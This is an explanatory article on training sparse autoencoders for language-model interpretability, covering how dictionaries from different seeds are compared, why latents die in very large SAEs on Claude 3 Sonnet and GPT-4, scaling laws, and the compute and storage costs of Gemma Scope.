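# Training sparse autoencoders at scale: cost, instability, and features that differ between runs

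## What a sparse autoencoder is and how two of them are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal components. Most SAE research concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. Each layer of such a model represents every token as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. An SAE trains on these vectors, called activations, and the model that produces them is called the subject model.

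### Neurons, features and superposition

Reading an activation vector one number at a time, as the outputs of individual neurons, reveals very little about the input when those neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Many neurons are. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

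One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in very small networks. A network can give each feature its own direction in activation space (a fixed pattern of values spread over many neurons) instead of its own neuron. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. The drawback is interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Interference stays low if each feature is absent from most inputs, because two features are then seldom active at the same time.

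Their introductory example had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was present in every input, the network represented only the two most important features. When the features became sparse, it represented more of them, using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though it fits the polysemantic neurons people find there.

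If the hypothesis holds, finding a model's features is a problem mathematicians already knew as sparse coding or dictionary learning. The task is to take a large number of activation vectors and find a set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, such that each vector is approximately a sum of just a few of them. Working out which few directions make up a given vector means recovering a long list of numbers from a short one. This is possible only because nearly all the numbers in the long list are known to be zero, and even then the exact problem is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE as an approximation that needs little compute and can handle billions of data points. They also worried that stronger methods might find features that the subject model itself cannot read.

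### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector of $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows. The dot product of row $i$ with $x$ gives a score for latent $i$, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ then sets most of the $n$ scores to zero. The result is $z$, the list of latent activations. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ columns, each a direction in the subject model's activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector plus the columns of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's activation.

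A latent is a row of the encoder together with the matching column of the decoder, and the full set of decoder columns is the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reserve the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent. The distinction matters because whether latents correspond to features is disputed.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss of the form

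$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S(z)$ is a penalty that grows as more latents are active, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. For a dictionary of fixed size, using fewer latents per token generally makes the reconstruction worse.

This loss has no term for concepts or meaning, so any interpretability in the latents is a by-product of sparse reconstruction, and it is easy to construct cases where the latents are not interpretable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) notes that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering its directions densely through the space, and would reveal no structure. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if two features always occur together,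 no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Four ways to force sparsity

The main SAE designs date from 2023 and 2024 and differ mostly in $\sigma$ and $S$. The oldest in language-model work is the L1 autoencoder, also called the ReLU or standard SAE. Its $\sigma$ sets negative scores to zero, and its penalty is the sum of the activations. That penalty shrinks the activations of useful latents along with the rest, which harms reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also describes how halving the encoder's weights and doubling the decoder's would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Training usually prevents this by holding every decoder column at length one.

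A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and zeroes the others. It needs no penalty, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing $k$.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces an autoencoder that applies the same limit to a whole batch. For $m$ tokens, it keeps the $m \times k$ largest activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to, so some tokens use a single latent and others use more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

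A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes any score below it and passes higher scores through unchanged. Training penalizes the number of active latents. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from scores close to the threshold.

A few quantities describe the result. Dictionary size is $n$, the number of latents, and the expansion factor is $n/d$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons with expansion factors from 1 to 256, the largest having 131,072 latents. The working dictionary can be smaller than its nominal size, because some latents stop activating during training and become "dead". Sparsity, often written $L_0$, is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower $L_0$ means a sparser code. Explained variance measures the reconstruction:

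$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over tokens. An SAE that always returned $\bar{x}$ would get 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The normalised error that Gao and colleagues report is the fraction on the right, so subtracting it from 1 gives the explained variance.

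### The hope of a complete list

Much of the interest in these dictionaries comes from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted reason to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. With a complete list, an auditor could make claims about every feature in the model. One such claim might be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that together carry out a computation). Elhage and colleagues did not expect to show that a model has no deception features at all, since a model that represents the world will also represent its unsavoury parts.

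In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gave "a model will never lie" as an example of the claims safety researchers would like to make. He suggested that enumerating over a complete set of features might let researchers account for all of a model's behaviour, but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the aim of many SAE researchers as finding a canonical set of features. Such a set would be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no feature divides into smaller ones. Not everyone who built SAEs committed to this aim. Bricken and colleagues had earlier written of a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which others derive, but they took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

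Paulo and Belrose point out that hopes of this kind seem to assume that the network has a unique, objective decomposition and that SAEs can find it. A fairly easy way to test this is to train two SAEs on the same activations and change only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. If both runs recover the one true list of features, their lists must match.

Disagreement between two runs is evidence against at least one of the two assumptions, but it doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence for them, because two runs of the same method can make the same mistake.

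### Why latent number 5 has no counterpart number 5

Running the test takes more than lining up the two sets of weights, because the latents of an SAE have no inherent order. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which shuffles a list, and $P^{\top}$ its inverse, which restores the original order. Shuffle the encoder's rows and biases with $P$, and rearrange the decoder's columns to match. The output (leaving aside the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$) becomes

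$$W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_{\text{enc}}x + Pb_{\text{enc}}) = W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ applies the same rule to each latent regardless of its position. (In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the thresholds must be shuffled along with their latents.) The shuffled SAE is the same function with the same dictionary, but comparing it with the original position by position would show almost no resemblance. Two independent runs that had learned identical features would look just as unrelated, because the random starting weights determine each feature's position.

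*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) appears to be an exception. It compares two training runs on PaliGemma 2, a model that handles both images and text. Decoder columns at the same position had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and more than 99.5% of latents had their best match at their own position. Runs with independent random starts would almost never match this way. The study measures how far each latent has moved from the same-numbered latent of a base dictionary, so most likely both runs began from that dictionary's weights and the seed affected only the training after that. Two runs that share a starting point are much more likely to agree than two that start independently.

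The same problem can affect researchers who reuse published dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, was initialised with the same seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

### Measures of similarity

Every measure below is based on cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

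Mean maximum cosine similarity finds the most similar latent in dictionary B for each latent in dictionary A, then averages those similarities. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used it in an early comparison of seeds, which found ordinary SAEs similar from run to run. The measure is simple and quick, but unrelated dictionaries score above zero because the best of many random matches is always somewhat positive. Two dictionaries of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions score roughly 0.15. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), a study of models trained on chemical structures, computes a baseline from random vectors, which seems like good practice. Another weakness is that several latents in A can match the same latent in B.

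Hungarian matching removes that weakness by requiring a one-to-one pairing. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the greatest total similarity without trying every possibility. Paulo and Belrose run it twice, once on the decoder columns and once on the encoder rows. They count a feature as shared if both matchings pair the same two latents and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in each. Requiring both is deliberately conservative. In their SAEs the decoder starts as a transposed copy of the encoder, but the two diverge during training, so two latents can add the same direction to the reconstruction while activating in different circumstances. Such latents are unlikely to represent the same concept.

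A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two directions are almost never that close by chance, even though only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The threshold is still a convention. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a stricter threshold lowered the share of reproducible features in every type of SAE tested but didn't change how the types ranked. Percentages based on 0.7 are therefore better for comparison with one another than as absolute figures.

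PW-MCC, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, keeps the one-to-one pairing and drops the threshold. Song and colleagues adapted it from the literature on independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents with decoder columns $a_i$ and $b_j$,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} \rvert}{\lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert b_{\pi(i)} \rVert},$$

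where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. It equals 1 only when the dictionaries are the same up to the order and scale of their columns. Because of the absolute value, exactly opposite directions also count as a perfect match. That is a little odd for SAEs, whose activations are never negative, so that a latent can push the reconstruction only one way along its direction.

### A worked example

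Take two dictionaries of four latents each, with these invented decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| A4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Under nearest-neighbour matching, A1 and A2 both map to B1, A3 maps to B3 and A4 maps to B4. The mean maximum cosine similarity is (0.96 + 0.75 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4 = 0.77, and two of the four latents in A have a match above 0.7. The score does not show that B2 is unmatched.

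One-to-one matching can pair B1 with either A1 or A2, but not both. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 contributes 0.96 + 0.66 = 1.62 to the total, while the opposite arrangement contributes 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15, so the algorithm pairs A2 with B2 even though A2 is closer to B1. The PW-MCC is the average over the four pairs, 2.99 / 4, or about 0.75. Only the pair A1–B1 now exceeds 0.7, so just 25% of the features count as shared, even if the encoder matching agrees on every pair.

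Another two dictionaries might have matched cosines of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.10. Their sum is again 2.99 and the PW-MCC is again 0.75, but three of the four pairs clear the threshold, so the shared fraction can reach 75%. These dictionaries agree almost perfectly on three features and very little on the fourth, whereas the dictionaries in the table agree closely on one feature and vaguely on the rest. The mean alone does not show this difference. The shared fraction alone is also inadequate, because it would be zero if every matched pair had a cosine of 0.69.

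The study of molecular transformers found the same gap in real dictionaries. It compared SAEs of different sizes, and in the deeper layers the mean similarity diverged from the share of features recovered at a cosine above 0.9. Reporting several figures together is one sensible response. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, gives the mean and median matched cosine along with the fractions above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

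### Following one feature through many runs

Figures of this kind describe a pair of dictionaries. With many runs available, one can ask about a single feature instead, and that is the approach of Gerasimov and colleagues. They take one SAE as the anchor and count how many of $N$ other runs contain a decoder column whose cosine with the anchor's column $e_i$ is at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is that count divided by $N$:

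$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The bold 1 equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. Their main experiment has 96 runs, so there are 95 comparisons for each anchor. They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, which requires a match in at least 91 of the other runs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which allows a match in at most four. Features in between belong to neither group.

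This rule is nearest-neighbour matching, so A2 in the worked example would count as reappearing in dictionary B because it resembles B1. Gerasimov and colleagues accept this because comparing neighbours takes far less computation than solving an assignment problem for every pair of runs. The choice seems to make little difference to their results, since replacing the rule with Hungarian matching produced nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose likewise found their shared fraction essentially unchanged when they switched to maximum cosine similarity. Reappearance probability uses only decoder columns, so a feature can reappear by this definition and still fail the test for a shared feature, which also requires the encoder rows to match.

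## Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: why latents die in large autoencoders

Comparing seeds requires training the same SAE at least twice, and by 2024 AI companies wanted SAEs so large that training just one was hard. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an attempt at a very large SAE that year, and both had to deal with dead latents. The countermeasures from that period are still the baseline for new methods in 2026.

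### Two large efforts on production models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three L1 autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, halfway through the network. They chose this location because the vector is smaller than the model's layers of neurons, so SAEs take less compute to train on it, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the explained variance was at least 65%.

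At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The autoencoder was too large for one GPU, so they split it 512 ways. They also wrote code that skips the zeros among the latent activations, and reported that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest sizes. They still lacked the compute to train it to convergence. The width of GPT-4's activation vectors is not public, and Anthropic withheld Sonnet's size for competitive and safety reasons, so outsiders can't calculate how many arithmetic operations either effort took. Each effort covered only one layer, and covering every layer would multiply the compute required.

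Researchers can test an autoencoder by replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. Gao and colleagues found that the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

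Both teams counted a latent as dead if it had not activated over 10 million tokens.

| Subject model | Latents | Dead | Alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary is eight times the size of its second largest but has only about 4.3 times as many live latents. OpenAI's dictionary has more live latents than Anthropic's largest, at half the total size. This comparison is imperfect because the subject models, sparsity rules and amount of training also differed.

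The share of dead latents on Sonnet seems to have been higher than Anthropic's earlier experience suggested. The SAEs followed a recipe Anthropic had published a month before, in the April issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024). In the runs behind that recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and the team had trained dictionaries of several million latents without trouble. On Sonnet, 35% of the latents were dead in a dictionary of about that size. Anthropic had warned in the April issue that the reconstruction error at the start of training grows with dictionary size, which might cause problems for a large enough dictionary.

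### How a latent dies

The cause lies in how training updates a latent's weights. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on one token, $w_i$ the encoder row of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder column and $z_i$ its activation. If the latent is active, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \lVert e \rVert^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert e \rVert^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e \cdot d_i)\,x.$$

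Gradient descent turns the decoder column $d_i$ towards the error, the part of $x$ that the reconstruction is missing. If $d_i$ points roughly along the error, the encoder row moves towards $x$, which raises the latent's score on similar tokens. If $d_i$ points the other way, the row moves away from $x$ and the score falls. When the latent is inactive, the gradients for the column and the row are both zero.

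A latent may start with a random decoder column that doesn't help reconstruct the tokens that activate it. The reconstruction loss then lowers its score on those tokens. In an L1 autoencoder, the sparsity penalty lowers the score further each time the latent activates. After enough updates, the score is below zero on every token or, in a TopK autoencoder, never among the $k$ largest. The latent then gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so its weights don't change and its scores remain too low to activate it on the next batch.

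A dead latent can become active again, but only by chance. In a TopK autoencoder, its rank depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own, and many encoders subtract a shared bias that continues to train. A change in the other scores or in the bias can bring the latent back above the cutoff.

The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that most latents in the widest SAEs of Bricken and colleagues activated extremely rarely and had no obvious interpretation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work, found that the encoder rows of these latents were nearly parallel and that their common direction was the same across seeds. Their decoder columns were indistinguishable from random. Anthropic attributed this to the latents never having learned a useful decoder direction. Each time one activated, training pushed down its encoder weights,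 until almost all the remaining weight was on a few neurons with a weak, steady activation across the whole dataset. Weight on those neurons acts like a negative bias and helps keep the latent off.

When SAEs trained from different seeds are compared, dead latents lower any similarity score that includes them, because a decoder column that is still essentially random will almost never have a close counterpart in another run. Two SAEs could have a mediocre average score even if all their live latents matched.

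### Why larger dictionaries lose more

With $k = 32$, the average latent in a dictionary of 131,072 is active once every 4,096 tokens. With 2 million latents, it is active about once every 65,000. Each latent therefore gets fewer updates in which to learn a useful direction, and it competes with more latents for the same 32 places. A related reason, according to the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that once some latents have captured the common patterns, it is hard for the rest to improve the reconstruction.

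Gao and colleagues measured how many latents die using GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that is older and much smaller than GPT-4. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their test runs died. They compared countermeasures using autoencoders with 2 million latents and $k = 32$.

Dead latents waste compute mostly in the encoder, which has to score every latent to find the largest scores. This step takes up much of the compute in OpenAI's optimised code. By the end of Anthropic's largest run, about 22 million of the 34 million scores for each token belonged to latents that almost never activated. Dead latents also make reconstruction worse, because they left only 12 million of that dictionary's 34 million directions usable. Gao and colleagues found substantially higher error when many latents were dead.

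The 10-million-token rule is a convention, and it probably counts some working latents as dead. A latent for something that occurs once in 20 million tokens would usually be counted this way. This is a minor issue in small dictionaries but may matter in one with tens of millions of latents, where many useful latents should activate rarely.

### Resampling, matched starts and the auxiliary loss

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents in 2023. At intervals during training, they gave these latents new weights based on inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A resampled latent starts with a direction that the dictionary lacks, so it activates on at least some tokens and gets a gradient.

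In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a blog post on SAEs for one-layer language models, reinitialising latents with random weights did significantly worse than resampling of this kind in several dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. With Anthropic's version, the subject model's predictions improved sharply at each resampling point, while the number of active latents jumped and then quickly fell almost to its old level.

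Another measure, which takes less compute, is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that $w_i$ and $d_i$ are parallel. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted this in 2024. The gradients above suggest why it helps. If a latent is active, its encoder row points partly along the input, and with this initialization its decoder column does too. Early in training the reconstruction is poor and the error resembles the input, so $e \cdot d_i$ tends to be positive and the latent's score rises. If the encoder and decoder directions are random and unrelated, $e \cdot d_i$ is negative about half the time, and training lowers those latents' scores.

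OpenAI combined this with an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents a job of their own. At each step it takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to rebuild the error that the main reconstruction left behind:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

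Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the activations of those dead latents and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. This term gives the dead latents a gradient that moves them towards what the live latents fail to capture. A latent that becomes useful enough will rank among the $k$ largest on some token and rejoin the main reconstruction. The encoder has already computed the scores, so AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation. On GPT-2 small, with either AuxK or the matched start, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell during training.

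AuxK is based on ghost grads, an Anthropic method that also trained dead latents on the reconstruction error. Anthropic reported in February 2024 that ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones in early tests. The team had also found a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made results worse. They said they didn't understand well when or why the method helped.

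The TopK rule itself does not explain OpenAI's low death rate, because the L1 autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison also had few dead latents, sometimes fewer than the TopK ones. The L1 runs used resampling on GPT-2 and introduced the L1 penalty gradually on GPT-4. Anthropic's recipe also introduced the penalty gradually and used the matched start, but it had dropped resampling and ghost grads because so few latents were dying. Dropping them is one plausible reason for the dead latents on Sonnet, though nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the run.

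### Scaling laws for error, compute and learning rate

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens, so a lab with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more latents and longer training. Anthropic and OpenAI both fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

Templeton and colleagues tracked the training loss, which is the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. When they split the compute budget optimally between latents and training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They considered the loss a useful proxy for the quality of a dictionary but had little confidence that it was the best one. Dictionaries with similar losses can also differ in other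 ways. In one Anthropic comparison, halving the number of latents and training twice as long changed the error and penalty by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents per token by 30%.

Gao and colleagues objected to choosing a dictionary this way because a wider dictionary can reach a lower error more easily even if its latents are no better, and researchers train SAEs to get the latents. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew as about $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. Since compute is proportional to latents times tokens, it grows as roughly $n^{1.65}$ on GPT-4. Doubling the dictionary then takes about three times as much compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 45 times as much.

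For GPT-4, the normalised error at convergence followed

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k).$$

The first term shrinks as latents are added, but the second doesn't depend on $n$, so it remains as a floor at any dictionary size. Gao and colleagues were initially unsure whether there should be a floor and suggested that part of the activations may be unstructured noise.

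The error falls slowly as latents are added. At $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16 million, or 58% and 70% of variance explained. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the 16-million-latent autoencoder never converged. The floor accounts for 0.20 of each error. Halving the part above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents at $k = 32$ and about 23 times as many at $k = 128$.

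The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, has to fall as the dictionary grows. The largest rate at which training converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so quadrupling the latents halves that rate. The best rate for training to convergence was also about a quarter of the best rate for a limited budget. Anthropic likewise found that the best rate fell as compute increased, following a power law. A rate chosen on a small SAE is therefore too high for a large one, and this may contribute to latent death. Gao and colleagues noticed that lower rates left fewer dead latents, though they did not test this formally.

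Across a series of subject models built like GPT-4, with $k$ held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The usual interpretation is that more capable models represent more things. Gao and colleagues started from that hypothesis, and the result fits it. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, and 32 directions may cover less of a longer vector. Holding $k$ constant doesn't separate the two explanations.

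### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Error only indirectly indicates whether a dictionary contains a particular concept, so Templeton and colleagues also checked directly. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt that mentioned it, took the five most active latents on the last token and had Sonnet write an explanation of each latent. A person then judged whether any of the explanations referred specifically to the concept. They compared these judgments with how often the concept's name occurred in text resembling the SAE's training data.

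Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and very rare ones had none. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion living latents, some thirty times the total number of latents in Anthropic's largest.

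This test has some weaknesses. Word counts don't distinguish "lead" the metal from "lead" the verb. The SAE's training data also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the test can't show which of the two determines the threshold. And a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

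By this rule, a dictionary's coverage of rare concepts depends on how many of its latents are alive, so a dictionary that loses 65% of its latents also loses its rarer concepts. Sonnet can name every London borough when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. An auditor who relied on the dictionary as a complete list of features would miss many that the model has, mostly rare ones.

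The rule also affects how much data a larger dictionary needs. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if each latent's concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured slower growth, with the exponents of 0.6 and 0.65 above, but accepted that this trend must break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens on which each latent gets a gradient would approach zero. If the proportional rule is right for very large dictionaries, compute grows with the square of the number of latents, and ten times as many latents take 100 times as much compute instead of 45.

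### Dead latents since 2025

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) described a new recipe for JumpReLU autoencoders, with two measures against dead latents. One is a small extra loss on every latent whose score is below its threshold, so that inactive latents always receive some gradient. The other sets the encoder biases before training so that about 10,000 latents activate on each input, whatever the size of the dictionary. The sparsity penalty then rises over the whole run, whereas the 2024 recipe brought it to full strength in the first 5%. Anthropic called the extra loss "extremely helpful" but gave no death rates, so it is unclear how much of the problem remained.

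More recent work puts much of the blame on the activations themselves. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained identical SAEs, with the same auxiliary losses, on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3. In the layers with many deaths, some dimensions had a large average value and varied little from token to token, so every activation vector contained nearly the same offset. Write $\mu$ for the average vector. A latent's score before the bias is

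$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

If $\mu$ is large, the first part dominates and is the same for every input. A latent whose random starting row points away from $\mu$ then has a negative score on every input. Another may have a positive score but always rank below the latents that point more directly along $\mu$. Both are dead before the first update. The remaining latents tend to be active on almost every input, so they aren't useful either.

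*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found a different geometric cause. The outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, occupy only a small part of the available dimensions, and latents with random starting directions mostly point outside that part. Across Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama models, SAEs had more dead latents where the activations had fewer effective dimensions. This correlation could have other causes, but starting the latents inside the dimensions the outputs occupy substantially reduced the number of dead ones and improved the reconstruction, which supports the causal claim.

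These results suggest that dictionary size only partly explains why latents die. They also help explain the surprising result on Sonnet, since a training method that works on one model's activations can fail on another's.

Latents also die in small dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard L1 autoencoders with only 4,096 latents. The paper's method, which restricts how the weights can move during training, brought the share close to zero on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, two small open language models, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. It also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents. Anthropic's largest dictionary has roughly 500 times as many, and it is still unknown whether the method would work at tens of millions of latents.

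## Gemma Scope: what it costs to cover a whole model

Anthropic and OpenAI each trained their largest dictionaries on a single layer. To trace a computation through a model, a researcher needs dictionaries at every layer the computation passes through. Google DeepMind built such a collection in 2024 for its openly available Gemma 2 models and published enough figures to show what accounts for most of the cost.

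### What Gemma Scope contains

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They covered three sites in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the layer's block of neurons) and the residual stream at the end of the layer. For each site, they trained one autoencoder with 16,384 latents and a wider one, with 65,536 latents on the 2B model and 131,072 on the 9B model. Full coverage therefore required (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 autoencoders. They also trained autoencoders of other widths, up to about a million latents, on a few layers, and autoencoders with 131,072 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 27B.

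These counts include each configuration only once, but the developers trained each one at several sparsity levels, for a total of more than 2,000 autoencoders, or about five per configuration.

The narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion, and all the others on 8 billion. If the convergence trends that OpenAI measured on GPT-2 and GPT-4 also hold here, a dictionary with 64 times as many latents needs 12 to 15 times as many tokens. The million-latent dictionaries are 64 times as wide as the narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens, so they are probably further from convergence.

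Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope used at least $6 \times 10^{22}$. It also took up about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of disk space.

### Running the model, storing activations and training

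To produce activations, a lab runs the subject model over billions of tokens of text. One pass yields the activations of all layers and sites, so a lab that saves them to disk needs to run the model only once, however many SAEs it then trains.

Lieberum and colleagues stored activations on disk instead of streaming them from the subject model straight into training, because they wanted to be able to try new sparsity levels and retrain SAEs at will. At 32-bit precision, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site of one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 110 terabytes. By their calculations, storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They thought streaming would be better for a lab that had limited or slow disks, or that knew all its training settings in advance.

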